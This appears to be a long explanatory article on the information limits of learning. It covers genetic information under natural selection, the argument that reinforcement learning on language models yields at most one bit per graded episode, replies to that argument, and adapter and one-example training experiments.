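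With Yudkowsky's figures of three billion meaningful letters and one error per 100 million, each copy of the genome acquires 30 new mutations. In a population of clones, only about one child in 10¹³ would have no new mutations, and mutations would accumulate. In MacKay's sexual model, when nearly all letters are good, selection removes 0.62·√M mutations per generation, where M is the number of bad letters in a genome. The population would settle where this equals 30, at about 2,300 bad letters out of three billion, with half of its children surviving in each generation.

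That result assumes perfect truncation, free mixing of genes and additive fitness, so it doesn't show that a real mammal could maintain three billion meaningful letters. But it does show that a 25-megabyte ceiling doesn't follow from one bit of selection and an error rate of one in 100 million alone. Hledík and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a simulation without truncation, in which each good variant multiplied an organism's fitness by 1.01.

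Yudkowsky's calculation is about right for a different case, where an organism reproduces without sex or selection has to remove each error separately from a sequence that must be exact. The limit is then close to 1/μ. For this error rate, the strong-selection formula gives 69 million positions per unit of cost, not far from Yudkowsky's 100 million.

The claimed one bit per generation is likewise a reasonable rough figure for C in mammals, where C is the effect of selection on each parent drawn. It limits what the whole gene pool can learn only under the conditions that Hledík found for Worden's result, which are that chance plays no part and there is no recombination. The LessWrong summary had concluded only that Worden must either be wrong or have made additional assumptions. The original post explicitly applied the limit to sexual species too.

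In the addendum, Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation but continued to think that species gain on the order of one bit per generation, because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation and dogs do not seem more complex than dinosaurs. This view is compatible with the newer results, which limit what selection could do under good conditions but do not predict what it usually does. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a tenth of the human genome could in theory fill with information in about a million generations, but they think it unlikely that this happened.

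Yudkowsky also pointed to the Human Genome Project, which found fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes. That count is weak evidence for a low total, because much of the DNA under selection does not code for proteins. Hledík and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. They expect these regions to hold less than two bits per letter, since other sequences could often serve the same function. The rest of the genome could still hold considerable information in total, spread so thinly that selection on any one letter is too weak to detect.

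No one has yet measured the total for a real genome. Counting the letters of the human genome that are under selection gives 49 megabytes, which would exceed Yudkowsky's ceiling, but Peck and Waxman show that such counts are unreliable when genes interact. They propose a different measure, reproductive information. It is the amount by which the theory of natural selection reduces uncertainty about which type of organism actually lives in a given place, for someone who already knows how fit each possible type would be there. Biologists could apply it to visible traits as well as DNA, and to groups of organisms as well as single ones.

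Hledík's thesis also considers how much genetic information organisms need, using gene regulation as an example. Proteins that switch genes on and off have to bind at the right places in the genome, so the DNA there has to be specific enough. In Hledík's theory, larger populations maintain more information and reach higher fitness. Selection also favours regulatory systems that need less information to reach the same fitness, so a species can become better adapted without its genome holding more bits.

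## The case that reinforcement learning gains at most one bit per episode

The bound of Hledík and colleagues grows with the number of parents drawn in each generation. The comparable unit for a language model trained by reinforcement learning is the episode. Several authors have argued since 2025 that an episode with a pass-or-fail reward can supply at most one bit.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, argues that policy gradients supply O(1) bits per episode, meaning an amount that doesn't grow with the episode's length. The reward affects the weights only through the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the group's average, and each episode has a single advantage however many tokens it contains. In supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce a given text, the amount arguably grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If episodes run to thousands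 of tokens, reinforcement learning therefore absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token.

The company applied this argument to its own training run on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which at one bit per attempt comes to 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company therefore expected to be able to freeze the model's eight billion weights and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training its smallest adapter, which had three million weights, worked as well as training the whole model. This result fits the argument but is a weak test of it, because three million weights could hold far more than 320,000 bits.

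### How one bit can change billions of weights

The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) explains why a single update can change every weight in a model yet carry at most one bit of information from a pass-or-fail grade. The update from one episode is the advantage multiplied by a list of numbers, one for each weight. The model can compute that list before anyone grades the attempt. Someone with a copy of the old weights and the attempt could therefore prepare two complete updates in advance, one for a pass and one for a failure. The grade only determines which one to use. With a batch of B episodes there are at most 2^B possible updates, so B bits are enough to pick one.

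Subtracting the group's average doesn't add bits either, because the resulting advantages are all calculated from the same pass-or-fail grades. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is 15/16 and each failure's is −1/16, so the success has 15 times the weight of a failure.

Supervised learning differs because the text comes from outside the model. The model could not have worked out the next token in advance, so each token can give it new information.

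### Deriving the limit

Let S be the objective, meaning whatever determines which attempts the grader passes. Let τ be the attempt, r its reward and g the resulting update. The starting weights are known throughout. *sft v rl* derives the limit in three steps.

1. The algorithm computes g from τ and r alone, so the data-processing inequality gives I(g;S) ≤ I(τ,r;S).
2. The attempt depends only on the starting weights and on the random numbers used for sampling, so by itself it reveals nothing new about S. Any new information comes from the reward, which means I(τ,r;S) = I(r;S|τ).
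3. A reward cannot reveal more than its own entropy, so I(r;S|τ) ≤ H(r|τ).

The last quantity, H(r|τ), is the uncertainty about the grade that remains after reading the attempt. On average it cannot exceed the uncertainty of someone who hasn't read it, which is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the pass rate. H(p) is 1 bit when p is one half and less everywhere else.

Reading the attempt can remove much of the uncertainty about its grade. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* mentions models that fail because they don't put the final answer in the required box. Once a model has learned that rule, the grade of an unboxed answer gives it no information, even if half of all attempts still fail.

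Here p is the probability of a pass as estimated before grading. This can differ from the measured pass rate, so H(p) calculated from measured pass rates is an approximation. If a model always gives the same answer to a question and nobody knows whether that answer is right, the first grade provides up to one bit, even though the pass rate is exactly 0 or 1 and the H(p) calculated from it is zero. The limit of one bit per episode holds in either case.

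A batch of B episodes supplies at most B·H(p) bits, so a hundred episodes with a 10% pass rate supply at most 47 bits. They supply that much only if the grades are independent, and grades for attempts at the same question usually are not.

*sft v rl* proves a tighter limit for questions with a single right answer. Suppose several attempts produce M different final answers. At most one can be right, so there are only M + 1 possible sets of grades, which supply at most log₂(M + 1) bits. Sixteen attempts with 16 different answers supply at most 4.1 bits, and 16 attempts with only three different answers supply at most 2. The grades usually supply less than this maximum. If 1,000 answers are equally likely to be right and the model tries 16 of them, the grades supply 0.18 bits on average, because all 16 are very likely to be wrong.

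If every question used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a single right answer, the limit would fall from 512 bits per update to 131. The lower limit doesn't apply to programming tasks, because many different programs can pass the same tests.

### Graded and step-by-step rewards

A reward with n possible values can carry up to log₂ n bits. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), which trains models on tasks without a checkable answer, gives limits of 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and 16 bits for a reward stored as a 16-bit number. It estimates that feedback on every token of a 1,024-token response could carry about 17,600 bits, since each token comes from a vocabulary of 150,000.

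These are upper limits, and a grader may supply much less. A grader who gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 supplies about one bit per grade, however many points the scale has.

If a grader marks each of an episode's T steps right or wrong, the limit becomes T bits, and *sft v rl* gives an example that reaches it. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Qi Lu, 2025) summarizes a related analysis, Yingru Li's *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. For an episode with a single advantage, Li's limit is log₂ B bits, where B is the batch size. That is 9 bits for a batch of 512, so the entropy limit, which is at most one bit for pass-or-fail rewards, is stricter. If each step has its own advantage, Li's limit is the entropy of the rewards, which can be large when the grader scores many steps.

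### What the derivation assumes

The second step of the derivation holds only if the model writes its own attempts. If an expert supplies a correct solution, the text itself adds information from outside. Under the simplifying assumptions of *sft v rl*, such a solution provides log₂(1/α) bits, where α is the chance that the model would have produced a correct one. A solution that the model would find once in 1,000 attempts therefore provides about 10 bits. Finding it by trial and error takes about 1,000 graded attempts, so the model gains only about a hundredth of a bit per attempt.

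The same step fails if the algorithm learns from error messages or failed tests as well as the final grade. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore attributes the bottleneck to the single outcome reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself, and proposes learning from the messages too. The derivation fits a long programming task less well than a mathematics problem that the model answers in one go.

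Even when both assumptions hold, the reward may carry much less information than its entropy. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who choose between two outputs without paying much attention. The chance that a person picks the first output is σ(η + βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in quality, β is how strongly that difference affects the choice, η is a bias towards one side, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If β and η are both zero, each choice is a coin toss, with one bit of entropy and no information about quality. When β is small, the information is proportional to β², so halving β leaves a quarter of the information.

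### Rewards compared with labels

A label gives the right answer, while a reward shows only whether the model's answer was right. In the simplest comparison, the answer is one token, and the model gives the correct token a probability of p. Seeing the label then provides −log₂ p bits, while having a guess graded provides at most H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy.

| Pass rate | Label, −log₂ p (bits) | Reward, H(p) (bits) | Label ÷ reward |
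|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 | 92,000 |

The last row roughly matches an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A label gives the model the right token, but with rewards alone it has to guess, and nearly every reward rules out just one of the 100,000 tokens. A batch of 1,000 guesses has a 99% chance of containing no success. When a success occurs, it changes the weights sharply, so progress is erratic as well as slow.

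Above a pass rate of 50%, the reward provides more information than the label. At 90%, the reward provides 0.47 bits and the label 0.15. On a chart with a linear scale for pass rate, this range fills half the width, so the two methods look fairly evenly matched. Averaged evenly over pass rates from 0 to 100%, a label provides 1.44 bits and a reward 0.72.

Proponents of the one-bit view plot the pass rate on a logarithmic scale instead. Because pretraining follows power laws, they assume that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation, whether from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 or from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The width of each stage of training on a logarithmic scale is then proportional to the computation it takes. There are nearly 17 doublings between one in 100,000 and certainty, and only the last is above 50%. Averaged over this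 scale, a label is worth 8.3 bits and a reward 0.21, a ratio of 40.

The assumption is rough, since power laws describe the average error over a large body of text, and the pass rate on any one task can stall or jump. The label column also overstates the information gained in pretraining. Even a well-trained model assigns a low probability to a name or number that nobody could have predicted, and −log₂ p counts that unpredictability as information.

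The comparison still explains why developers pretrain a model before training it with reinforcement learning, and why they choose problems of moderate difficulty. It may also help explain why self-play succeeds in games, where a player facing an equally strong copy of itself wins about half the time.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moving pass rates towards 50% speeds up training. The baseline algorithm makes eight attempts at each task and skips the task if all eight pass or all eight fail, because every advantage is then zero. It keeps 99% of tasks at a pass rate of 50%, 57% at a pass rate of 10%, and 8% at a pass rate of 1%.

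The researchers changed the starting point of some attempts. If one or two of the eight had passed, the model tried again from partway through a successful attempt, and if six or seven had passed, from partway through a failed one. On software tasks, models with 14 and 32 billion weights matched the baseline's best score in about half and two thirds of the usual time, respectively. Most of the saving came from needing fewer updates, and the rest from reusing text the model had already generated.

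This is good evidence for training near a 50% pass rate, but it doesn't show that entropy is the reason. Zhu and colleagues point out that the share of tasks the filter keeps and the number of success–failure pairs in a group both peak at 50% too.

### Bits per token as episodes get longer

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the one-bit limit to estimate how much a model can learn per token and per unit of computation. Ord estimates that a token in pretraining can carry at most about 16 bits. The average falls to about 11 bits once a model knows how common each token is. The preceding text makes the next token even more predictable, so Ord estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

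Ord checks this figure against GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He assumes that it has about 10¹² weights, which occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. This gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised Ord, because filling all of that space with information from the text would require perfect learning and perfect storage. He guesses that waste in learning roughly offsets waste in storage. The check shows that the model had room for 3 bits per token, but not that it retained them.

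For reinforcement learning, the estimate depends on episode length. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a low figure for reasoning models of that period.

Tasks that involve hours of work need far more tokens. The evaluation organisation METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output.

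| Tokens per episode | Most bits per token | Pretraining's 3 bits ÷ this figure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 |

All three rows assume a pass rate of 50%. At 1%, the reward has a twelfth of the entropy, so the gap is 12 times wider.

Ord treats the computation per token as about the same in both kinds of training, so the gap in information per token is also the gap per unit of computation. He concludes that for the longest tasks, reinforcement learning offers roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. The gap may be larger in practice because, as *How Can LLM RL Work* points out, a model has to generate an episode one token at a time, which uses hardware less efficiently than processing a finished text.

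The gap also widens as developers train on longer tasks. When Ord wrote, METR had found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. A model that learned only from whether a month-long project succeeded would get at most one bit per month.

Ord acknowledges that he is comparing two ceilings, and pretraining might fall much further below its ceiling than reinforcement learning does. But if a model of GPT-4's assumed size learned less per token in pretraining than reinforcement learning's ceiling for million-token episodes, it would finish pretraining with less than one bit for every 100,000 weights. For 10,000-token episodes, the figure is one bit for every 1,000 weights. Given how many facts such models can recall, the first figure is very hard to believe and the second is not much easier.

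Ord is less sure how much the gap matters. Developers could score partial success, although he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also grants that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about wording.

Reinforcement learning had clearly worked by the time Ord wrote, so he had to explain how it could do so while learning so little per episode. He hypothesized that the low ceiling limits the range of tasks a model can do more than its skill at any one of them. DeepMind's early game-playing systems reached superhuman scores in single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining on a vast range of text, by contrast, gave models abilities that even their developers didn't know about until the public tried them. Ord expected fewer unexpected abilities as reinforcement learning took up more of the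 training.

*How Can LLM RL Work* argues that a few bits can be enough for substantial progress, but it describes a similar limit. It concludes that reinforcement learning can master a task when the pretrained model is only a few bits away from doing it well, but could not teach a model a language from scratch.

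## The case that one bit per episode understates reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, a language model that can barely do a task may master it within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and large gains sometimes appear after about ten. At one bit per episode, ten updates of 512 episodes each supply at most 5,120 bits. Pretraining, at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, supplies that much in about 1,700 tokens, or two to three pages of text, and nobody would expect so little text to produce gains that large.

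### Bits about the task

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with Ord and found the speed of reinforcement learning puzzling. In July 2026 Millidge proposed that reinforcement learning is fast because every bit in a reward is relevant to the task, while the relevant bits in pretraining are far outnumbered by bits about wording.

Dwarkesh Patel discussed the question with Millidge, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten in the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). O'Neill said that the pass rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, according to 张's Chinese press summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*.

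Such a jump can take very little information. Suppose a model can use 200 approaches to a type of problem and picks one at random each time, but only one works. Its pass rate is 0.5%, and the only information it needs to improve is which approach works, which amounts to log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A batch of 512 attempts has a 92% chance of including at least one success, and a single success identifies the right approach. The algorithm may need several more updates to make that approach dominant, but those updates require no new information.

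In this example, the model improves greatly while learning at most one bit per episode. This is possible because the model could already carry out the successful approach from start to finish.

Relevance makes up for the whole gap with pretraining only if very few pretraining bits are useful. With 10,000-token episodes and a 50% pass rate, pretraining supplies 30,000 times as many bits per token, so the two methods supply equally many useful bits if one pretraining bit in 30,000 is relevant to the task. With million-token episodes, that share falls to one in three million. Millidge doesn't estimate the real share. It could easily be that low for a narrow skill, such as using one company's software tool. That seems less likely for mathematics in general, since many textbooks and web pages cover it.

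In one argument, Millidge compares policy gradients with fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning trains on every token, so by a count of bits per token it should do far better than policy gradients, but in practice it does worse. Millidge concludes that the extra bits are noise.

When a model is fine-tuned on its own successful attempts, the text of those attempts adds no extra bits. The model wrote them itself, so the only information from outside is the grade that decided which ones to keep. For a single update on fresh attempts, this fine-tuning can be identical to reinforcement learning. A policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline adds up the changes that make each successful attempt more likely, and fine-tuning on the successes does the same. Any advantage of reinforcement learning must come from other differences, such as making failed attempts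 less likely or drawing new attempts after every update.

The comparison also shows that Millidge's description of the reward as pure signal is more accurate for the grade than for the update. The algorithm reinforces every token of a successful episode equally, so it must average over many episodes to separate the decisions that mattered from the rest. Millidge acknowledges that the signal may have high variance, and assumes that the grader rewards what the developers want.

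The argument is stronger when someone else wrote the text. A model that learns from another author's solutions has to match the wording of every step, including many choices that don't affect the answer.

Millidge also notes that when developers sharply reduce the learning rate during pretraining, which sets the size of each change to the weights, a model's prediction error drops quickly over hundreds or thousands of updates and then levels off. The model had apparently been receiving useful information that noise kept it from using. Millidge suggests that reinforcement learning produces a similar drop for one task instead of a small improvement on everything, which would explain why models have such uneven abilities. The analogy is plausible, but Millidge presents it as speculation, and the drop in pretraining error is weak evidence of how much of the noise comes from irrelevant text.

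Much of the credit may belong to an intermediate stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text resembling the behaviour developers want, often worked solutions written by other models. 张 reports Millidge's estimate that this stage takes a model 80% of the way to the state it reaches after reinforcement learning. Mid-training raises the pass rate, so each reward carries more information, and it leaves the model less to learn from rewards.

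Relevant rewards don't help a model without such preparation. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so its rewards would all be zero. Millidge therefore rules out learning a language from rewards alone, and thinks the same shortage of bits explains why earlier systems needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games.

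### One success can carry 20 bits

The AI researcher Rishabh Agarwal objected that a reward should change the weights more when it confirms a one-in-a-million solution than when it confirms a one-in-ten solution. He is right in terms of information, because a success with probability p provides −log₂ p bits. That is 3.3 bits for a one-in-ten success and 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million success.

A single success can supply more than one bit because the limit of one bit per episode applies to the average. At a pass rate of one in a million, a million attempts contain one success on average, worth 19.9 bits. Each failure provides only about 0.0000014 bits because it was almost certain, so the 999,999 failures add 1.4 bits in total. The million episodes supply about 21 bits, or 0.00002 bits each, which is the entropy H(p) for that pass rate.

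Ordinary policy gradients do not fully reflect how surprising a success is either. The only success in a group of 16 gets the same advantage whether its chance was one in ten or one in a million. An improbable attempt may still produce a larger update, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, but those gradients do not depend on the grade.

In an earlier post, Patel claimed that rewards provide more information than labels when the pass rate is above 50%. Commenters pointed out that this comparison isn't like for like. The label's −log₂ p bits apply to a single outcome, where the correct token is the one to which the model gave probability p, while the reward's H(p) bits are an average over success and failure.

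Suppose a model accurately gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It learns 1.49 bits on average from seeing the correct token (the label), and 0.91 bits on average from sampling a token and being told whether it is correct (the reward). At a 90% pass rate with only one alternative, the label and the reward both provide 0.47 bits, and with several alternatives the label provides more. A reward therefore provides at most as much information as a label, so this correction slightly strengthens the case against reinforcement learning.

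### Feedback beyond the final grade

Susan Zhang, another AI researcher, replied that the one-bit limit belongs to single pass-or-fail rewards, which developers can replace with step-by-step grades.

A related reply is that episodes already contain information beyond the grade. A model working as an agent runs programs, searches the web and reads the results. If it calls a function that has been renamed, the error message may include the new name. If that name was one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, learning it provides 10 bits, whereas a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit on average.

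Current policy gradient methods use this information only indirectly. They train the model on the tokens it writes, not on the text its tools return, so it doesn't learn to predict the error message. During the episode, the model can read the message, correct the call and pass the task. The update then reinforces the whole sequence, including the wrong call.

Some of the information in the error message can still reach the weights. The model wrote the new name when it corrected the call, so a successful episode makes that name more likely, at least after a similar error message. In principle, this lets an update carry more than one bit, because the attempt includes information that did not come from the model. But the update still depends on the reward, so if every attempt in a group fails, the algorithm learns nothing from any of the messages.

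Training the model to predict the messages would capture more of their content, but it would bring back the problem of relevance, since most of a long error log is irrelevant to the next task. It could also damage other abilities. According to 张, O'Neill observed that after hundreds of small supervised updates, models start to lose general abilities they had learned earlier. O'Neill said that reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better, but for the same reason it can add only limited new knowledge.

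### Whether few bits explain slow scaling

If a shortage of information limits reinforcement learning, the effect might show in how performance grows with computation. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines this growth in charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%.

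Ord infers that matching a gain from longer thinking takes twice as many tenfold increases in computation for reinforcement learning. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times as much thinking improved a model about as much as 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. An equal gain from reinforcement learning would therefore take 1,000,000 times as much computation. Ord wrote that this poor scaling fits his earlier estimate of how little information reinforcement learning receives.

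A commenter found a flaw in the connection. Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of computation, C:

score = a + b·log₁₀ C.

If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation for the same information, its score is

a + b·log₁₀(C/10,000) = a − 4b + b·log₁₀ C.

A fixed disadvantage in bits, however large, lowers the curve by a constant amount, but a tenfold increase in computation still adds b points. The disadvantage has to grow during training to explain why each tenfold increase adds fewer points.

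Ord agreed that the theoretical explanation did not have quite the right shape, and said he had meant the link qualitatively. The two then considered what could make the disadvantage grow, and the best candidate was episode length. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average response grew roughly linearly, from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computation grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many updates. Each tenfold increase in computation then produces half as much improvement as it would if length stayed fixed.

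| Way of improving the model | Scale-up that matches 100 times the pretraining |
|---|---:|
| More thinking time | 1,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, Ord's estimate from the charts | 1,000,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, if growing episodes are the only handicap | 10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, the commenter's guess | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Longer episodes therefore leave a factor of 100 unexplained. Ord noted that the explanation would fit exactly if thinking time scaled as efficiently as pretraining, but the estimates he had used contradict that. The commenter suspected that models were also overfitting to a limited set of training problems, which developers could fix with more and better data.

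The evidence for the slope is thin. It comes mostly from one company's charts of one kind of test, and Ord says other companies often keep such curves confidential. Longer episodes dilute the reward, but they are also part of what the training achieves, because in Ord's own analysis most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning.

### How expectations have moved

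In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling up reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times, and then an end to easy gains. Patel was also sceptical of rapid progress and, early in 2026, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). An important reason was progress in mathematics, where models had gone from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks the same combination of persistence and broad knowledge will work in AI research, because it too consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results.

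These results weaken any argument that progress will be slow because each episode yields few bits. They do not show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, mid-training or longer thinking. They also come from a field where computers can check answers and so grade enormous numbers of attempts. Ord still sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, which fits his expectation that reinforcement learning would deepen particular skills more than it broadened them. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

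In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel changed the forecast because models achieved more than expected despite these weaknesses.

None of the replies overturns the limit in the case it was derived for, a pass-or-fail grade on an attempt the model wrote without outside information. Zhang's reply and the one about observations are arguments that the limit does not cover all reinforcement learning, and long tasks with tools are already a partial exception. Millidge accepts the limit but argues that it matters little for a model already close to success. Agarwal's 20 bits are part of the average that the limit describes.

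## Experiments on how much information reinforcement learning writes into a model

If each graded attempt supplies at most one bit, a training run cannot supply more bits than it has attempts, and a small set of trainable weights should be able to store them all. Researchers have tested this by freezing most of a model's weights and training only the rest.

These experiments usually use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA keeps each matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows, so at rank 1 they have only 8,192 weights between them. Training adjusts only A and B. Their product can still change every entry of the sum, but the rank limits how complicated the change can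 be.

### Rank 1 against full training

Thinking Machines matched full training on MATH with an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. Rank 1 was also enough on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Both runs used Llama-3.1-8B. The company avoided Qwen models for these runs because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning taught. It tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, and every size reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise. A larger run with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for all sizes. Both adapters and full training led the model to backtrack and check its own work.

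The adapter has three million weights. At about 2 bits per weight, a figure the company takes from earlier research, it could store six million bits. That is 19 times the 320,000 bits that the grades in the MATH run could supply.

Tan, Du and Feng checked that storage figure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) by training adapters on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. Each sequence held 704 bits. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

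The company's supervised experiments are stronger evidence than the success of an adapter with so much spare capacity. In those experiments, small adapters first learned as fast as full training, then fell behind after a number of updates that depended on their rank, as if they had run out of capacity. A typical dataset takes about one bit per token to memorize, so six million bits of storage would fill up after roughly six million tokens. The reinforcement learning runs showed no such slowdown.

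### Thirteen trained weights

To find out where an adapter does become too small, Morris and colleagues built one that can shrink to a single weight. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the main components of each matrix W and prepares a few fixed random ways of recombining them. Training sets only how strongly to apply each one:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P matrices are random. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share. In an adapter with 13 weights, each weight adjusts the whole model.

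Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trained weights, and to 95% with 120. Training a single weight added about four points. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 weights and 84% with 120.

In a separate table of results, the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K, a figure Morris and colleagues took from another group's evaluation. From that baseline, training 13 weights would add about three points instead of 15, and much of the 15-point gain may reflect the prompt and the expected answer format.

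The results on harder problems are less exposed to this doubt. After training on the most difficult MATH problems, the model improved as follows.

| Trained weights | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests | Share of full training's gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |

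Thirteen weights of 16 bits each hold at most 208 bits. The researchers also chose the best of seven learning rates, which adds at most 3 bits. So anyone who already has the original model and the random matrices needs only about 26 more bytes to produce a model that scores 91% on GSM8K.

In the GSM8K run, the model attempted each problem four times in each of three passes, for 90,000 attempts in all. If every grade had supplied a full bit, the adapter could have stored at most one in every 430 of those bits. Its small size therefore reflects how little the model needed to change, rather than a limit of one bit per episode.

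Reinforcement learning found a setting of the 13 weights that gives 91%, so supervised training did not fail at this size for lack of capacity. Supervised training adjusts the weights to make the reference solutions more probable, word for word, and so uses the same few weights to fit wording. This is the best experimental support for Millidge's argument that rewards are useful because all their bits concern the task.

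The base model matters at least as much as the reward. Larger models needed fewer trained weights to come within 5% of full training. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

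A short description also limits how much an adapter is likely to overfit. There are only 2²⁰⁸ possible 208-bit adapters, too few for one of them to fit thousands of problems by luck. If the base model had not already seen the problems, a standard statistical bound implies with 95% confidence that an adapter of this size trained on 7,500 problems has a true accuracy within ten percentage points of its training accuracy. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain similar guarantees.

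### One training problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training data instead of the weights. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem, with 1,024 attempts at it per step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, compared with 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Training on a single geometry problem instead raised average accuracy over six tests from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on all 1,209.

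The run on the sail problem supplied far fewer bits than one might expect from its million or more attempts. The grader accepted only the answer 12.8, although the true value is closer to 12.7. The untrained model gave 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so learning that 12.8 was the accepted answer supplies log₂(1/0.063), or 4 bits. After that, anyone can predict an attempt's grade from its final answer. Selecting the problem from the pool of 1,209 adds at most 10 bits, and picking the best of the saved models adds a few more. The model may also have learned from the grades what format the grader accepts.

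The training curve is consistent with this count. The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average score on the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By the end, its solutions to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, while its solutions to test problems stayed readable.

Some of the gain did not require correct grades. Wang and colleagues normally add a term to the training objective that rewards varied output. Training with that term alone raised MATH-500 accuracy to 63.4%. Setting the grader to accept only 929725, an answer the model almost never gave, raised it to 64.4%. They attribute a large part of the improvement, whether the model trained on one problem or many, to correcting the format of its answers. Before this training, the model sometimes repeated a filler word and never reached an answer.

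The effect is also much smaller in some models. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average from 17.5% to only 19.0%, though training on the full set raised it to only 19.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Gains without information about the answers

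Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about which answers are correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on the same attempts with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, when its developers had begun training it on more task-focused data.

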